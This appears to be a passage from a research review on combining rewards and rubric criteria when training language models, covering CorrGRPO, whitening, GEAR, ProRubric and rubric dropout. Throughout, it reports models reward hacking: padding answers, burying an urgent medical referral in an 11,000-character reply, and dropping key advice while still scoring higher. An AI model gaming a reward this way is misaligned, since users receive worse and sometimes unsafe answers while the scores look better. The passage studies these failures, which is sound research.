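*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses the correlations between rewards to change how much the model learns from each prompt. It adds up the rewards as GRPO does, then divides by the square root of the sum of all the entries in their correlation matrix. With seven uncorrelated rewards the divisor is √7, or 2.6, and with seven identical ones it is 7. Prompts on which the rewards agree therefore have less influence. A duplicated reward still counts twice when the method compares answers to the same prompt, because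 those answers all have the same divisor. On four coding benchmarks, the largest model trained solved an average of 51.5% of problems with CorrGRPO, compared with 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO.

### Whitening the rewards

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove the double counting that GDPO leaves. It normalises the rewards across the batch and then whitens them to remove the correlations, as Shen and colleagues did with rubric criteria. The whitened rewards can keep their names because this form of whitening, unlike principal components, keeps each one as close as possible to its original.

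Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that whitening makes sense only if each weight is meant to apply just to what is distinctive about its reward. If a weight is meant to set how much a point of the original reward is worth, correlated rewards need no correction.

Whitening can also produce negative weights, as it can with rubric criteria. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the lighter one gets a negative weight whenever

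correlation > 2ab / (a² + b²)

If two rewards with weights of 1 and 0.3 are decorrelated before they are added, the smaller weight becomes negative in terms of the original rewards once their correlation exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the original rewards become 2.94 and −2.01. The smaller weight turned negative when Olaleye and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics, with a weight of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a correct answer in the requested format. Most correct answers were in the right format, so the two rewards were nearly identical at the start. Correct but badly formatted answers gained most, and the model learned to write them. Its average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while its accuracy kept rising.

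In tool calling, whitening caused no such collapse, but it didn't improve the final model either. With three rewards, the whitened method's training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's, but its accuracy on new prompts was lower (43.8% compared with 44.6%). With four rewards, it was about three percentage points less accurate than GDPO. The method also changes how the rewards are normalised, so these differences may not come from whitening.

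Olaleye and colleagues advise developers to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or to leave them unwhitened. For HelpSteer2's goodness score, developers could average helpfulness and correctness into one score, then decide how much weight to give coherence.

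## Training a model on rubric scores when criteria depend on each other

A reward model scores every answer on the same few attributes, so a developer only has to merge overlapping ones once. Rubrics written separately for each question are harder to tidy, because each can overlap in its own way. Developers still train chatbots on them, usually with a normalised weighted sum like the one that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used for medical and science questions:

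reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if a judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

A language model wrote the criteria and labelled each one as essential (weight 1), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). Its instructions required every criterion to make sense on its own but didn't mention overlap between criteria.

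One published example is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

| Criterion | Weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 19% |
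| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 19% |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 13% |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 13% |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 13% |
| Interprets the blood result used in the formula | 0.3 | 6% |
| Doesn't overlook the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 17% |

Two criteria reward the same calculation and together have 32% of the weight. Two others reward the same warning and together have 30%. Only one criterion covers the dose, so an answer that recommends 400 mEq and gets everything else right still earns 81%.

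### Why training magnifies the error

When an examiner ranks a fixed set of essays, a duplicated criterion can only change their order. Training changes a chatbot's answers to increase the reward, so a fault in the reward affects what the chatbot learns to write.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and three of them ask for clear organisation in different words. A model earns 30% of the reward for learning to open with a tidy summary and 10% for learning to make a difficult diagnosis, which is much harder.

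Duplicate criteria have this effect only when answers differ on them. The training method GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt, so a criterion that all of them meet gives none of them an advantage, however often the rubric repeats it. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the model and dataset, got the same verdict for every answer in a group.

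In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied long training runs on a weighted sum. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on difficult questions from a different benchmark. Two judges graded the answers: GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training rewards, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

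Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a bulleted summary can satisfy on almost any prompt. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of overlapping criteria from that of other faults, such as a weak judge that gives high scores too easily.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

A weighted sum also gives credit for a criterion when the condition that makes it worth anything is missing. In the consultants' study of AI research agents, for example, correct arithmetic on invented figures was worth very little. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, distinguish two such relations:

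- **Prerequisite:** credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong.
- **Activation:** a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply mainly when the answer gives medical advice.

Their method, GEAR, links each criterion to its conditions and adjusts the judge's scores, starting with criteria that have no conditions. For a criterion with one condition,

adjusted score = judge's score × (a + (1 − a) × λ)

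Here, a is the adjusted score of the condition, treated as the probability that the answer meets it. The retention factor, λ, is the share of the credit that remains if the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation. If a criterion has several conditions, the formula has one bracket for each.

Suppose an answer scores 0.3 for factual accuracy and 0.9 for its use of evidence, and accuracy is a strong prerequisite for the evidence score. The evidence score becomes 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. A plain sum would leave it at 0.9, while hard gating, which removes all credit when the condition fails, would make it 0.

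The adjustment also changes which skill the model gains most from improving. With equal weights, raising the accuracy score by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total directly and another 0.07 through the evidence score. Raising the evidence score by 0.1 adds only 0.04. Accuracy now deliberately counts toward both criteria because evidence for a false claim is worth little.

GEAR's reduction double counts factual errors if the judge has already marked the evidence down for them. If the judge had lowered the evidence score to 0.4, GEAR would cut it again, to 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.18. Duplicate prerequisites cause a similar problem. If two criteria both ask for accurate facts and each scores 0.3, an evidence score of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.17. This could happen fairly often, since 30% of the criteria with conditions have more than one.

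Lv and colleagues trained two models with each way of combining scores, keeping the rubrics and the judge the same. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | HealthBench (medicine) | WritingBench (writing) | PLawBench (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the conditions, probably because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite can remove credit that the answer earned. GEAR also kept its lead with other judges, and in blind comparisons people preferred its answers in 73% of the pairs that were not ties.

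Lv and colleagues achieved about half of GEAR's gain with a simpler method, writing each condition into the text of the criterion that depended on it and then using a plain sum. The average score across both models and all three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A developer could try the rewording first, since it needs no new formula.

Both remedies require identifying the conditions. In GEAR, a language model does this once for each rubric, before training. The links matter, because shuffling them at random lowered the HealthBench score to 55.8, slightly below the score from a plain sum.

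Two people checked 180 of the links and judged 91.7% of them valid. The model had chosen the right type for 87.3% of the valid links, so about 80% of those checked were both valid and correctly typed. A HealthBench rubric has about 11 links, so at this rate about one would be invalid and could take credit away from a good answer. Nobody measured how many links the model had missed.

GEAR may also discount too much. When people judged that an answer met the condition, GEAR kept only 65% of the dependent criterion's credit, though hard gating kept even less, at 23%.

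### The same criteria, combined differently

Even when no criterion is a prerequisite for another, adding up the scores lets an answer make up for a serious failure by meeting several easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much damage this does by keeping the wording of the criteria fixed and changing how their scores are combined.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria specific to each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, never used in training, that physicians wrote about getting the main decision right, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

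Training on a plain sum of rubric scores raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 and made the answers four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in text.

Before any training, adding the name of a relevant item to an answer without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. A model could therefore increase its reward by dropping the advice and mentioning one more item.

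Two alternatives kept every criterion word for word. One sorted the criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The other had the judge read the whole list and give one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues had also found this slightly better than summing scores for each criterion. A third, ProRubric, rewrote 20 to 30 criteria as two to five paragraphs and gave each paragraph a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

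| Method | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| All-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. The last three rows differ too little to rank, given how much results varied between training runs.

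Grouping helps because meeting an easy criterion adds little to the score when the answer fails the rest of its group. Suppose a group has three easy criteria, each met 90% of the time, and a hard one met 10% of the time, all independently. If the criteria are summed, each is worth a quarter of the group's points. If the group is all-or-nothing, a one-percentage-point improvement on the hard criterion raises the expected score nine times as much as the same improvement on an easy one, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 while 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.08.

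But grouping criteria does not remove double counting. A group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, so adding a copy of a criterion increases the group's weight unless the developer sets group weights separately.

None of the methods that trained on rubric rewards came close to the original 54.1. When two judges compared answers without seeing a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a plain sum, but they disagreed about whether ProRubric was better than no training. ProRubric still adds its group scores together, so writing more can still raise the reward, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

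The repair was also less general than the medical results suggest. The table shows how training on a plain sum changed appropriateness in four fields, using a smaller set of questions.

| Field | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 |
| Science | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 |
| Writing | +16.0 |

In dialogue, a single overall score helped about as much as ProRubric. In science, the changes that kept the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered there too. The paper does not firmly explain the improvement in writing.

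Training a model to imitate good answers worked better than any of these rewards. Each answer was the best of six by rubric score, and the model reached 66.3 for appropriateness. This suggests that a rubric can be good enough for choosing among existing answers but still be a poor target for long training. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because a more capable model may have written the answers.

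*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar conflict between rubric scores and overall quality, but attributed it to what the criteria reward. In 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and 8.6% was for avoiding something. The two explanations are compatible, because summing scores lets a model gain points by adding material, and criteria that mostly reward inclusion give it many ways to do so.

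### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with the test model described earlier, so the reward is an estimate of one underlying quality. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can get different rewards, because the estimate depends on which criteria they meet.

Near-duplicate criteria break the model's assumption of local independence, which is that verdicts on different criteria are independent among answers of equal quality. A simplified case with two levels of quality shows the effect.

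Suppose 80% of good answers and 40% of poor ones mention a drug's side effects, and an answer is equally likely to be good or poor. An answer that mentions them then has 2 to 1 odds of being good, a probability of 67%. If a paraphrase of the criterion is also on the list, the answer passes that too, and the model doubles the odds again to 4 to 1, or 80%, even though the second verdict added no information.

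Yazdani and colleagues tested the assumption using 48 answers to each prompt. They fitted the model, then checked whether pairs of criteria agreed more than the estimated quality could explain. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, 14% to 24% did, depending on the dataset, compared with 10% to 12% in simulated data that satisfied the assumption. Among pairs with the least similar wording, there was almost no excess.

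This is good evidence that overlapping wording causes the problem, but the test probably understates the problem. It measured similarity by shared words, so two criteria that ask for the same thing in different words could be ranked among the least similar pairs. It also left out any criterion that all 48 answers met or all failed. Merging near-duplicates before fitting the model would remove the worst cases.

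The gain over a plain sum reported earlier for one model did not carry over to two others. One scored 0.2 points lower on criteria met than with a plain sum, and the other scored 0.1 points higher. But the models trained this way wrote shorter answers on every dataset than those trained on a plain sum. For the smallest model, typical length grew by 22%, compared with 134% under a plain sum. Given what happened to the long medical answers, the shorter length may matter more than the small gain in criteria met.

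### Equal weights with unequal effects

The formula for a rubric reward counts each verdict as a pass or a failure, but some developers use the judge's confidence instead. They subtract the log probability that the judge answers "no" from the log probability that it answers "yes", so confident verdicts count for more than uncertain ones.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that equally weighted criteria can then have unequal effects, because a judge separates good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. They define a criterion's gain as

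gain = average score of answers that meet the criterion − average score of answers that don't

Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 12, 5 and 5, and an answer scores 0 on any criterion it fails. An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 12/3 = 4. An answer that meets only the other two scores lower, at 10/3 ≈ 3.3, even though it meets more criteria.

If every criterion had the average gain of 7.3, the second answer would lead by 2.4 points. The imbalance shifts the result 3.1 points toward the first answer, so the second ends up 0.7 behind. Real scores also contain random error, which can help or hurt either answer.

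Fan and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the judge and found that 99% of pairs came out in the right order when the imbalance favoured the better answer, but only 86% when it favoured the worse one. Yes-or-no verdicts also had unequal gains, because the judge made more mistakes on some criteria than on others.

Equalising the gains made the rankings worse. It reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even when the correct verdicts were used to calculate each gain. This method divides each criterion's scores by its gain, which magnifies the random error on criteria that the judge can barely assess. Fan and colleagues instead limit how far apart two answers' scores on any one criterion can be. This ranked answers better than the other methods they compared.

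Their measure of success cannot detect double counting, because it defines the better answer as the one that meets more criteria. If a rubric lists clarity three times and accuracy once, a clear but inaccurate answer counts as better than an accurate but unclear one, so a method could score perfectly while still rewarding clarity three times.

### Training with and without a duplicate

None of these studies trained a model on the same rubrics with and without a duplicated criterion, so the harm duplicates do by themselves is unknown. *ARCO* (2026), which generates criteria for each step of an agent's task, shows that duplicates do occur. In one of its examples all seven criteria were identical, and in another all seven covered a single theme in different words.

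*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to testing the effect of duplicate criteria, with a variant that gave them, about 11% of the total, a weight of zero. Appropriateness was 25.3 with this variant and 26.0 with the ordinary sum. The variant also tripled the weight of critical criteria, ignored formatting and penalized needless medical tests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the duplicates. But if duplicates had been the main cause of the collapse, removing them should have raised appropriateness.

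Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that duplicate criteria do some harm. To reduce reward hacking, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a higher score every time. Leaving out about half raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

Duplicate criteria weaken this remedy. If three criteria state the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A second version groups criteria with similar wording and leaves them out together, so the requirement disappears half the time. This version raised the stronger judge's score further. But all three copies still count whenever the group stays in, so on average the requirement keeps about three times the weight of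 a single criterion.

Removing duplicate criteria automatically is difficult. *Rubricon* (2026) describes several checks that use language models to flag them. Deleting every criterion flagged by at least one check also removed distinct criteria, while deleting only those flagged by every check left duplicates behind. Neither approach consistently improved the rubrics. *CDRRM* (2026) removed one to three criteria at random and retrained a reward model, but random removal doesn't separate duplicates from criteria that matter.

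A researcher could test this directly by training several models on each of three sets of rubrics: the originals, the originals plus a paraphrase of one easy criterion at full weight, and the originals plus the same paraphrase with the criterion's weight split between the two versions. The researcher would then score all the models on separate criteria. Results from the second set would show the harm from a duplicate, and results from the third would show whether it came from the extra weight or from judging the same thing twice.
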